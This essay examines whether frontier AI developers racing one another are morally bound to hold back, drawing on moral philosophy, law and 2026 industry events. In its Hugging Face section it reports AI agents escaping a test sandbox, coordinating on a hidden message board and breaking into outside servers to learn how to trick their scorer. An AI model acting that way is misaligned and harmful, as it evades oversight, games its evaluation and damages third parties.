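# Whether an AI developer in a competitive race is morally bound to hold back, and how much it must give up

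## The question and the race it arises in

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete for the same customers, investors and engineers. Some of their leaders say the race is moving too fast for safety. This raises the ethical question of whether such a company has a moral duty to hold back and, if so, how much it must give up. Answers to that question also draw on law, engineering practice, formal models of competition and companies' past conduct.

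Suppose a developer, meaning a company that trains AI systems at or near the most capable level, is about to release a new system when its testers find that users can coax it into breaking into computers they have no right to enter. The repair will take two months, and the nearest rival is seven weeks behind. If the developer delays the release to make the repair, the rival will reach the market eleven or twelve days before it. Releasing on schedule would keep the developer ahead but expose strangers to the risk of break-ins.

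Waiting the two months would be an act of restraint, which here means any choice to go slower, release less or spend more on safety than would best serve the developer's competitive position. People who argue about such cases often treat three questions as one: whether the developer may wait, whether it must wait, and, if it must wait at all, whether it must wait the full two months.

### May, must, and how much

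Whether a developer may hold back is a real question because other people have a stake in the decision. Investors put in money expecting the company to try to earn it back. Employees hold shares and turned down other jobs, and customers have made plans around the new system. Some of these people could lose a lot. Martin points out in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell within days after the heads of several American developers called for a slower pace in September 2026.

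Still, the investors' objection is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, is a public benefit corporation. According to the investment researchers at Contrary Research, its directors have a duty to increase profits for shareholders but may lawfully put the company's stated mission first. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, goes further and says that developers that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports his remark alongside the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that rivals who slow down *together* need a waiver from competition law, because the authorities could otherwise treat their agreement as collusion. If both men are right, the lone developer in the example is freer to slow down than a group would be.

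What a developer led its investors to expect also matters. Anthropic filed for its initial public offering in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor who relied on it might therefore feel aggrieved by an expensive delay. But it is hard to see how that grievance could give the investor a right to have the company ship a system it knows is faulty.

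Sacks's remark shows at most that a developer may hold back, not that it must. An obligation requires someone with a claim on the developer, and the obvious candidates are people who have no contract with it. The owners of the computers in the example bought no shares and accepted no terms of use. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at length for shareholders but said little about the risks to everyone else. Such a filing is meant to warn investors, but the people he says it neglects are the ones who could have such a claim.

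The remaining question is how much the developer must give up. Restraint can set it back relative to its rivals in time, revenue, customers, staff or influence. Someone can accept that the developer must do something about the fault and still think that it need not spend the full two months repairing it. Perhaps a three-week patch would block most of the attacks, or the developer could switch off the dangerous ability and sell the rest. Separating how much the developer owes from whether it owes anything helps avoid two mistakes. A developer may conclude that it owes nothing because the full repair would set it back too far, while a critic may conclude that it must stop altogether because it owes something.

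### What a developer can give up

The least demanding form of restraint is to test a system for faults before release, guard the model against theft, and make sure that a model under test cannot reach the outside world. This takes staff time and computing power, but often little else. Some of the break-ins that AI systems carried out in 2026 resulted from failures of this kind. An outside contractor told Anthropic's models that they were working in a simulation but left them connected to the internet. According to the Hindustan Times, Amodei comes close to admitting that the summer's incidents were avoidable.

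Testing can cost a developer more than the tests themselves, though, because it is pointless unless the developer is willing to delay a release when the results are bad. A delayed release loses weeks of sales and, if a rival is close, customers who switch and don't come back.

A developer can also finish a system and withhold it, or just its riskiest version, from the general public. OpenAI did this in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a model that found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, only approved security customers may use it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is its public model, Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic sells it mainly to organisations that pass its checks, at the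 public model's price. Both companies can still earn money from the models they hold back. A developer may well give up less by withholding one product in this way than by delaying everything for a long time, so the order from smallest to largest sacrifice is only rough.

Pausing training is a different kind of sacrifice, because the developer keeps selling its current system but stops building the next one. This weakens its future position, and the loss grows for as long as rivals continue. Martin distinguishes a pause from "pacing", which means slowing improvement just enough to put safeguards in place first. He thinks an indefinite pause is impractical if one accepts the industry's belief that somebody will eventually build the technology.

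The most demanding way to hold back is to leave the field. A company that leaves gives up its revenue, its researchers, and most of whatever influence it had over how the others proceed, and it would struggle to get back in. More demanding forms of restraint do not necessarily do more good. Checking whether a test machine has an internet connection might prevent more harm than pausing training for a month.

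### Justification and excuse

If the developer ships the faulty system and people are hurt, it will point to the rival seven weeks behind, either as a justification or as an excuse. The philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) illustrated the distinction with a dropped tea-tray. If the person who dropped it says that an emotional storm was about to break out, he is offering a justification, because he claims that dropping the tray was a good thing to do. Saying that there was a wasp is an excuse, since he admits that dropping it was bad but doesn't accept the full blame.

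Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, states the standard view precisely. An agent is fully excused for an act if and only if the act was wrong and the agent is not at all culpable for it. In one of his cases, gangsters threaten to beat up a grocer, Dudley, unless he fires an excellent employee and hires their relative, and he gives in. Dudley is to blame if the threat is mild enough, and he did nothing wrong if it is horrific enough, so he is excused only if the threat is serious enough to remove the blame but not serious enough to make the firing right.

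A developer can cite competition as a justification or as an excuse. "If we had waited, a more reckless company would have led, and more people would have been hurt" is a justification, and whether it succeeds depends on what would have happened. "We would have lost the company, and nobody in our place would have done otherwise" is an excuse, and whether it succeeds depends on how much one can reasonably expect of people under pressure. A board deciding whether to ship can act on a justification but not on an excuse, because planning to be excused means planning to do wrong. An excuse also leaves everyone else with a reason to remove the pressure.

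Some acts in an emergency are hard to classify as either right in the circumstances or only understandable. The legal philosopher John Gardner imagines a fire engine driver who runs a red light on the way to a fire and badly injures someone in the resulting crash. Gardner thinks the classification might differ between legal systems, and that within one system it might depend on details such as the driver's speed. Developers who cite the race are often in a similar position, and how fast they move also matters.

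The division has other problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law*, many think that a person who justifiably harms an innocent bystander to prevent a greater harm still wrongs the bystander. A developer with a sound argument that its rival would have done worse might then still owe something to the people its own system hurt. A person who pleads duress also doesn't deny responsibility, but claims to have weighed the reasons and lived up to what others could reasonably expect. Duress fits a company better than the wasp example does, since a board that deliberates for a week is not reacting to a sudden shock.

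Bruno aims to undermine the standard view. He borrows a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, even if C happens to be the cure. Her ignorance changes which choice is right, rather than excusing a wrong one, and Bruno argues that duress can do the same. The developer with the faulty system is in a similar position. Even if nobody ever exploits the fault, shipping could still have been wrong given the evidence the developer had.

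Mistakes about rivals are harder to judge. Suppose the developer releases a system because it believes, on good evidence, that a reckless competitor is seven weeks behind, but the competitor is actually a year behind. In *Justifications and excuses*, Baron asks whether a person who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief is justified or only excused, and finds that philosophers disagree about how to draw the distinction at all. The question will come up often in the AI industry because companies keep their unreleased systems secret.

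### The race at the end of 2026

A race here is a contest in which developers gain by being first or ahead, so time spent on safety can set them back. At the end of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead it, with Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek behind. Observers disagree about the order. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, names Anthropic and Google as the two contenders, while a week earlier Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had named Anthropic and OpenAI. The three leaders all released new flagship models within ten days in November, and Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts twelve models in six weeks from those three and Meta. Developers compete partly for money, which buys the computing power for the next model. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian-language retelling of an article in The Economist, gives forecasts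 of Anthropic's annual revenue in 2030 that range from $414 billion to $636 billion, the higher one from a bank that managed Anthropic's share sale. But early leads have not lasted. OpenAI began the boom with ChatGPT and took in nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025; by the third quarter of 2026, on Pejic's figures, it trailed Anthropic by $10 billion to $17 billion, though the two companies count their sales differently. A better reason to want the lead is that AI systems may soon do much of the work of improving AI, in which case a small lead could help a developer gain a larger one. On Zvi's reading, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it reaches that point.

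Fears of harm from AI rest partly on past events. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a contained environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin counts that as a real loss of control, and he also cites the danger of misuse. Anthropic has described users who sought its model's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. The company's IPO filing goes further. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warnings about models that "resist shutdown", new models that arrive too quickly for anyone to evaluate them, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies that go public routinely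 list everything that might go wrong, so the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks possible than of what it thinks likely. Martin describes the leading companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the others won't take advantage.

Estimates of how likely the worst outcome is differ widely, and there is no series of past cases from which to calculate the probability. The AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI too clever for its makers to understand or control would inevitably lead to doom. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making its models safe, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Some critics see such warnings as advertising, and Sacks regards the accompanying calls for government action as requests for protection from competition.

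The strength of any duty to hold back depends on these estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that two months of careful work removes one thousandth of the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive and a risk of one in ten, the work saves 800,000 lives in expectation. With a risk of one in a million, it saves eight. A company could reasonably be required to give up far more in the first case than in the second. Some duties depend less on the size of the risk. For example, a fault that lets a system break into strangers' computers would be worth repairing even if AI never killed anyone.

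## The argument that competition does not excuse neglecting basic safety duties

A developer may grant that strangers have a claim on it and still say that the race leaves it no room to honour the claim. One can argue against that reply without showing that the race is wrong. The argument has four premises:

1. A developer that trains and tests the most capable systems exposes people who never agreed to it to a risk of grave harm.
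2. A few precautions would cut that risk substantially, at a cost the developer can bear.
3. Anyone who exposes others to a grave risk without their consent must take precautions of that kind, and is at fault for omitting them unless a justification or an excuse applies.
4. Pressure from rivals neither removes the risk nor makes the precautions impossible, and it supplies no justification or excuse for omitting them.

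It follows that a developer that omits the precautions is at fault, even if racing itself is permissible.

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. They can hardly claim that nobody warned them. Someone who finds that statement overblown can still accept the first premise because of the break-ins of 2026. The premise also doesn't imply that every risk imposed without consent is wrong. For example, we let people drive as long as their brakes work, even though they endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it.

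The word "bear" in the second premise excludes precautions that would bankrupt a company or delay it by a year. The argument still covers the test that found the fault in the earlier example, but it might not cover the two-month repair.

Developers dispute the last clause of the fourth premise. Having a rival seven weeks behind does not fix a faulty system, but it may change what happens if the developer waits. The claim that a worse developer would then win is a separate defence, and it applies mainly to long delays and complete halts. Putting a monitor on a test machine seems unlikely to give a reckless developer the lead.

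### The precautions on the list

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, they agreed to publish safety frameworks, evaluate the risks of their most capable models before and during deployment, and define thresholds of "intolerable" risk that they would not cross. The British government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined later. These commitments are voluntary, but California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, explain how they secure unreleased models and manage the risks of using them internally, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days. The leading developers also have their own frameworks, which broadly tie particular dangerous abilities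 to particular safeguards.

These documents overlap on four precautions, which make up the basic safety duties:

- **Testing.** The developer checks its systems for dangerous abilities, during development as well as before release.
- **Security and containment.** It guards its models against theft and keeps a system under test away from other people's computers.
- **A stated limit.** It says in advance which abilities or risks call for stronger safeguards, and doesn't go past that point without them.
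- **Truthful disclosure.** It tells the public and the authorities the truth about risks and incidents.

The documents differ most on when a developer must stop. Each Seoul signatory sets its own threshold. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in numbers (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, or over $1 billion in damage), but it names no stopping point and holds the developer to whatever framework the developer has published. Two of the leading developers have written frameworks under which a rival's conduct can change what they must do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling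 Policy dropped a promise to pause development whenever safeguards fell short; Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

Disclosure standards also differ somewhat. The Seoul signatories may withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would cause harm disproportionate to the benefit. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A system that broke into a company's servers and hurt nobody might therefore be reportable only under another heading, such as deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

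A list of precautions that companies have already agreed to is probably short and undemanding, so it is unlikely to cover everything a developer owes. It still suits this argument, because a developer that publicly promised a precaution cannot easily call it unreasonable.

### Duties for someone who should not be racing

Some critics think no company should be in the race at all, and they may find it odd to tell companies how to behave in it. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1963) studied such duties, which he called contrary-to-duty imperatives. They state what a person ought to do given that he is neglecting some other duty.

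In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. All four sentences seem true together, and none seems to follow from the others. Yet the first two appear to imply that he ought to tell them, while the last two imply that he ought not to. The standard logic of obligation either produces that contradiction or makes one of the sentences follow from another.

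One common repair treats a conditional duty as a basic notion, written O(B | A) and read "given A, B ought to be the case". It is true when B holds in the best situations where A holds. Suppose the best outcome is no race, the next best is a race with safeguards, and the worst is a race without them. Then O(no race) is true, and O(safeguards | race) is also true, because the best situations in which the developer races are those with safeguards. The two duties are consistent, and neither implies that the developer ought to race.

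A critic who thinks a company should shut down can still demand safeguards from it without conceding that it should keep operating. The company can't dismiss her demand just because she rejects the whole enterprise. Safeguards also don't satisfy any larger duty to hold back, so even a developer that contains its models perfectly may be wrong to build them.

A developer might instead argue that nobody obliged it to build useful AI or do any safety research, so whatever safety work it does is a bonus, and people shouldn't complain that there isn't more. Joe Horton (2017) discusses a relevant puzzle, the all-or-nothing problem. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. Most people think it is permissible to save neither, because the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one, because you could save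 the second without any further sacrifice. These two judgements seem to imply that, if you aren't going to save both, you ought to save neither. That can't be right, because a child you could have saved would die.

Horton's solution is to make the permission to do nothing depend on what you are willing to give up. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't cite that loss as your reason for not saving both. Similarly, a developer that has already accepted the enormous expense of training advanced systems can't use that expense to justify leaving out a monitor that would have added little to it.

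The analogy is imperfect because Horton's rescuer did nothing to endanger the children, whereas a developer creates much of the risk it is supposed to control. This difference counts against the developer, and it also makes the puzzle less troubling. It is sensible to tell someone whose participation endangers others to take the precautions or stay out, unless careless participation would do more good than staying out. A developer that believes its own careless participation would do more good is relying on the lesser-evil argument that joining a dangerous race is justified because the outcome would be worse if only others took part.

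### Hobbes, Carr and duress

The oldest defence comes from Thomas Hobbes. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), he writes that anyone who is modest and keeps his promises where nobody else does would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin". For Hobbes, we are always bound to want moral rules to prevail, but we are bound to act on them only when we have enough security that others will do the same. Juvshik raises a related worry in *AI Has a ‘Free Rider’ Problem*. If some AI companies voluntarily halted their experiments, others would profit by continuing and would also enjoy the safer world that the cautious companies had created. Juvshik concludes that governments must enforce restraint because goodwill won't suffice.

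Hobbes's exemption applies only when following the rules would mean certain ruin, and a delayed product launch usually doesn't meet that standard. The exemption also assumes that nobody can enforce the rules. Large developers in America are subject to courts, and where SB 53 also binds a developer's rivals, the developer has some of the security that Hobbes required, though much less against a competitor in China. One might add that the honest man's need for protection from those who prey on him gives him no reason to endanger bystanders. Hobbes would not have accepted this, because he thought that in a state of war everyone has a right to everything. But a company that relies on that doctrine would have to grant its rivals and its victims the same right against itself.

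Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968) compares business to poker, where nobody condemns a player for concealing the strength of his hand. Carr argued that business has its own rules, and that an executive who stays within the law need not meet the standards of private life. This is plausible for much of what AI developers do to one another, such as keeping release dates secret or hiring away each other's engineers. But poker players choose to play and stake their own money, while the owner of a computer that somebody else's AI breaks into never agreed to take part. Carr's rules also include the law, so a developer that hides an incident it is legally required to report violates his standard too.

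Duress seems to fit the case better, but criminal law usually defines it narrowly. The American Model Penal Code requires unlawful force, or a threat of it, that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. It also denies the defence to anyone who recklessly put himself in a situation where duress was probable. Competitors who threaten to sell a better product are not using force, and the leading developers entered the race knowing what it would be like.

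Ordinary moral judgement is more lenient than the code, as the case of Dudley the grocer suggested. A junior engineer who skips a check to keep her job may deserve considerable sympathy. The directors who set the schedule deserve less, since they could have changed it. A company facing certain insolvency has the strongest plea, but it can't afford the precaution, so its case falls outside the second premise.

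### What competition permits

Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) is perhaps the best answer to Carr, because Heath accepts so much of Carr's starting point. Heath agrees that competition exempts people from some everyday rules. A petrol station owner cutting prices needn't ask how he would feel if the station across the street did the same to him. Sellers as a group would be better off if none cut prices, but society deliberately keeps them competing on price because buyers benefit.

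On Heath's account, the exemption exists to benefit outsiders and covers only ways of competing that do so. Athletes may beat each other by training harder but not by taking steroids. In Hungary in 1994, paprika makers ground old lead paint into their product to improve its colour, and many people fell ill. Other producers came under pressure to copy them. Heath counts shifting costs onto outsiders, including threats to safety, among the chief wrongs of this type. A company that does this can charge less only because others bear some of its costs, not because it has become more efficient.

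Skipping a precaution to release sooner fits this description well. The developer saves staff time and computing power and its schedule looks impressive, while other server owners carry the risk. Heath thinks managers are usually the best judges of whether a gain comes from really reducing costs or from passing them on, which puts the burden of making that judgment on the developer's own executives.

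Heath is less severe about companies whose rivals cheat. He notes that an athlete who takes steroids puts pressure on every competitor to do the same, whereas a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations puts no such pressure on other surgeons. Businesses are in the athlete's position, and losing can be very costly. Heath holds that they must still "take the high road", even if they lose by it, and that a rival's misconduct is "at best an excuse" for copying it, never a justification. He also admits that competitive pressure would probably prevent any company from following all his rules in the near term.

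Heath allows that competition sometimes excuses misconduct, so the fourth premise can't be true of every precaution and every degree of pressure. He gives no measure of how severe the loss must be, but his reasoning suggests some conditions. The rival must actually be gaining from the misconduct, and the loss from refusing to copy it must be serious. His rule that companies should not oppose regulation designed to correct a market failure suggests a third condition, that the company has not opposed such regulation itself. A developer that lobbied against a safety rule binding all its rivals would be in an awkward position to complain later that it couldn't be careful alone without losing too much. These conditions will seldom hold for precautions that require little sacrifice, so the premise is safe if it is restricted to those precautions.

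Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, objects that Heath's approach doesn't apply to real markets. Heath derives his rules from the conditions under which perfect competition would be efficient, but he acknowledges that once one of those conditions fails, satisfying the others need not make the economy more efficient. The market for advanced AI has few sellers and many secrets, so a developer could ask why one more departure from the ideal should matter. This is a problem for Heath's theory as a whole, but less of one for the argument about developers, because the third premise rests on what people are owed when someone endangers them, and they would be owed that even if carelessness turned out to be efficient.

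### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and the other was a research model that it never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, it ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards, though on machines that it had tried to cut off from the internet. The agents got out, and according to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they compromised live systems at Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and that some 700 of them took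 part in the attack. The main purpose of the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it.

Hugging Face had no part in the tests and had not agreed to the risk. OpenAI was fulfilling its duty to test, but it created the danger by testing without adequate containment. The duties on the list don't work well separately, because a company that tests hacking ability on a poorly isolated machine may be more dangerous, at least until release, than one that doesn't test at all.

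Containment failed partly because the agents found previously unknown flaws in a software service. It would be harsh to blame OpenAI much for that alone, but its response to warnings is harder to defend. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders took the service offline and repaired it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

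OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July alert didn't grasp the importance of the message board, although the internal team had come across it weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI may also have neglected its stated limit. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have entered a risk category in which the company's policy required it to pause their development temporarily. Their assessment doesn't prove a breach. Whether a model has reached such a category is partly a matter of judgement, and OpenAI didn't know until 20 July that its agents had broken into another company.

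OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It told the public on 21 July, the day after it connected its agents with the attack, which Hugging Face had already announced. In August it published a long account and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But Forlini notes that it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The decisions that matter most for judging the company rather than its models, to let the run continue on 27 June and to restart testing after the repairs, fall outside that period or at its very edge. In October the firing of safety staff involved in the investigation led to a further dispute. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three of them published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI responded. The dispute alone doesn't show that OpenAI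 concealed anything about the break-in.

The best evidence that competition was to blame comes from a New York Times investigation, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say no new security measures followed. Cal Newport also relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted "increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic" and had been warned that this could lead to a hacking incident.

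These accounts make it likely that the race weakened OpenAI's precautions in general, but they don't show that it explains each failure. No published evidence connects the advice of 27 June with a release date, and the model that did most of the damage was never going to be sold. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, blames a culture that fixes problems only after they emerge. The two explanations overlap, because Robinson also says the company moved so fast that changing this culture from inside was next to impossible. OpenAI's own account also shows poor communication between teams, which can occur in a company with no competitors.

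Even if competition explains the executives' reply to the two employees, it would excuse them only if better monitoring had been impossible or ruinously expensive. OpenAI's later conduct suggests it was neither. The company already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mostly on internal coding work and much less on research. By 26 August it had extended the system, and OpenAI says the extended version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The extension was finished within about five weeks of the attack's discovery, and engineers could have done much of the work while other projects continued.

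That estimate may be too favourable to the critics. OpenAI knew what sort of behaviour to look for when it improved its monitoring methods, and a company in the middle of a scandal can move staff and computing power more freely than it could in the spring. A warning also does no good if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did in June. Still, OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it must keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed", and it did pause some of its work after the incident. It is hard to argue that the company could not have spent a few weeks preparing before the attack.

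OpenAI could still argue that its rivals were no better. DT Next reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their systems escaped from tests and attacked outside computers. If these rivals were saving time by neglecting containment, OpenAI has part of the excuse that Heath allows. But DT Next also reports that OpenAI has had the most known troubling incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, calls the problem in some sense specific to OpenAI, though he adds that the others were not much better. Developers under similar pressure seem to have had some room to be more careful, although the number of known incidents also depends on how hard each company looks for them and how many it reports.

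## The reply that a worse developer would win instead

A developer can admit that it could have taken more care and still defend its part in the race as the lesser evil, arguing that a more reckless company would otherwise have led.

William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, sets out the structure of the argument in *Principles for the AGI Race*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly most things a human can. Suppose Alice is considering an action that would have bad consequences for everyone else. She thinks it is justified because it improves her chance of beating Bob, the world would be better off if she won, and this benefit outweighs the harm. On Saunders's definition, anyone who reasons this way is racing, even if their speed has no effect on their rival's.

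### George and the weapons scientist

Philosophers discussed this argument long before AI companies used it. Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to this research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it much more zealously. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and he objected even more to the idea that it was obvious. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than what others do, and that George can't treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation.

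This objection applies better to George than to a company, though many of the engineers a company hires are in something like George's position. More importantly, George would take a job that someone else would otherwise fill, so he would not increase the amount of weapons research and might reduce it. A new AI developer adds a laboratory that buys its own chips and gives existing developers another competitor.

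Jonathan Glover examined the same defence in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his example, a weapons scientist agrees that his country would do better to drop the research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so it is hard to think of a wrong that this defence wouldn't cover. Yet he thinks it is difficult to rebut for anyone who judges acts by their results. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. As the philosopher David Lyons argued, a full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that someone equally qualified would replace him, and with that fact included, the question leads to the same answer as judging his act alone by its results.

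Glover thinks counting the side effects is more promising. A scientist who turns the job down can look for useful work, which the other applicants might not bother to do. His refusal may make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to keep up a lie for years. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same choice, as when people stop buying a currency because others have stopped. AI companies could easily start a spiral, since each reputable company that joins the race makes it easier for engineers and investors to back the next one.

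But Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. A scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other prospects, might do better to take the job. Even the point about hypocrisy is mixed for an AI developer. Amodei's call for a slower pace attracted attention partly because he runs a leading company, but critics could dismiss it as self-interested for the same reason.

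In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case in which two people shot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, because the other would have killed him anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. So two developers whose systems each let criminals into the same hospital's computers can't both escape blame by saying the other's system would have let them in anyway.

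In Parfit's better-known case of the Harmless Torturers, retold in the New Statesman (2025), a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the current for each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, although no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. In a similar case from Glover, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred plates. Under his principle of divisibility, when a hundred people together do noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it. Both cases apply better to hundreds of engineers who each build a small part of a dangerous system than to a handful of rival companies.

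None of this defeats the lesser-evil argument, because the two gunmen do nothing to reduce the harm, while the developer claims that its participation makes a catastrophe less likely. The argument therefore depends on how probable a catastrophe is with the developer in the race and without it.

### A worked example

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 30% if a careless rival wins the race and 15% if a careful developer wins. If the careful developer stays out, the rival is sure to win and the risk is 30%. If the careful developer enters and has a 30% chance of winning, the risk is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 30% = 25.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points lower. If the catastrophe were human extinction, the reduction would save 360 million lives in expectation, so the argument deserves serious consideration.

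The 4.5 points are the developer's chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the two companies' risks. Entry helps only if the developer adds less risk than that by speeding up the race, and that margin is smaller than it seems. Suppose the rival reacts by cutting its own tests, so that its risk rises from 30% to 37%. The total risk is then 30.4%, and the careful developer would have done better to stay out.

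If the careful developer skips its precautions, so that its own figure rises from 15% to 27%, the gap between the companies shrinks to three points and the gain from entering falls from 4.5 points to 0.9. The developer may reply that skipping the precautions makes it more likely to win. But even if it were certain to win, the gain would be three points, less than the 4.5 it would have achieved by keeping its precautions and having a 30% chance of winning. The defence of racing therefore depends on developers meeting the same duties they use it to excuse themselves from.

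This result doesn't hold for every precaution. If dropping one slow test raised the developer's own figure by one point, to 16%, and its chance of winning from 30% to 35%, the gain from entering would rise to 4.9 points. The lesser-evil argument can therefore justify dropping a slow precaution that achieves little, but it is much less likely to justify neglecting the basic safety duties, which remove a lot of risk for the time they take.

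The example makes two assumptions that favour the careful developer. The first is that every victory comes at the careless rival's expense. If the developer instead took first place from an equally careful company, the gain would be zero. The second is that the danger ends when somebody wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that catastrophic misuse or loss of control could happen long after the first AGI is built, with later systems or in other hands. They add that AI companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. A careful winner might therefore face a careless rival with the same system within months.

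### Rules for someone who races anyway

Saunders distrusts calculations like this one, because the person making them may be misinformed or biased. He proposes eight principles that should limit the damage if the calculation is wrong:

1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority for a decision that circumstances allow.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
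3. Have an exit strategy, with written conditions for leaving the race.
4. Keep accurate information about how close the rivals are.
5. Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing.
6. Make a serious attempt at the alternatives, such as negotiation.
7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles.

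The principle about overwhelming evidence was the most disputed. Saunders suggested that benefits 1.1 times as large as the risks wouldn't justify a dangerous action, while benefits ten times as large might, if the developer was confident its estimates weren't off by a factor of ten. Readers objected that a tenfold margin would cripple honest developers. One proposed looking instead at how many people without a stake in the decision had studied it carefully, and how far they agreed. Saunders conceded that on reflection he didn't endorse a tenfold margin measured in percentage points of existential risk. He preferred something like 95% confidence that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias.

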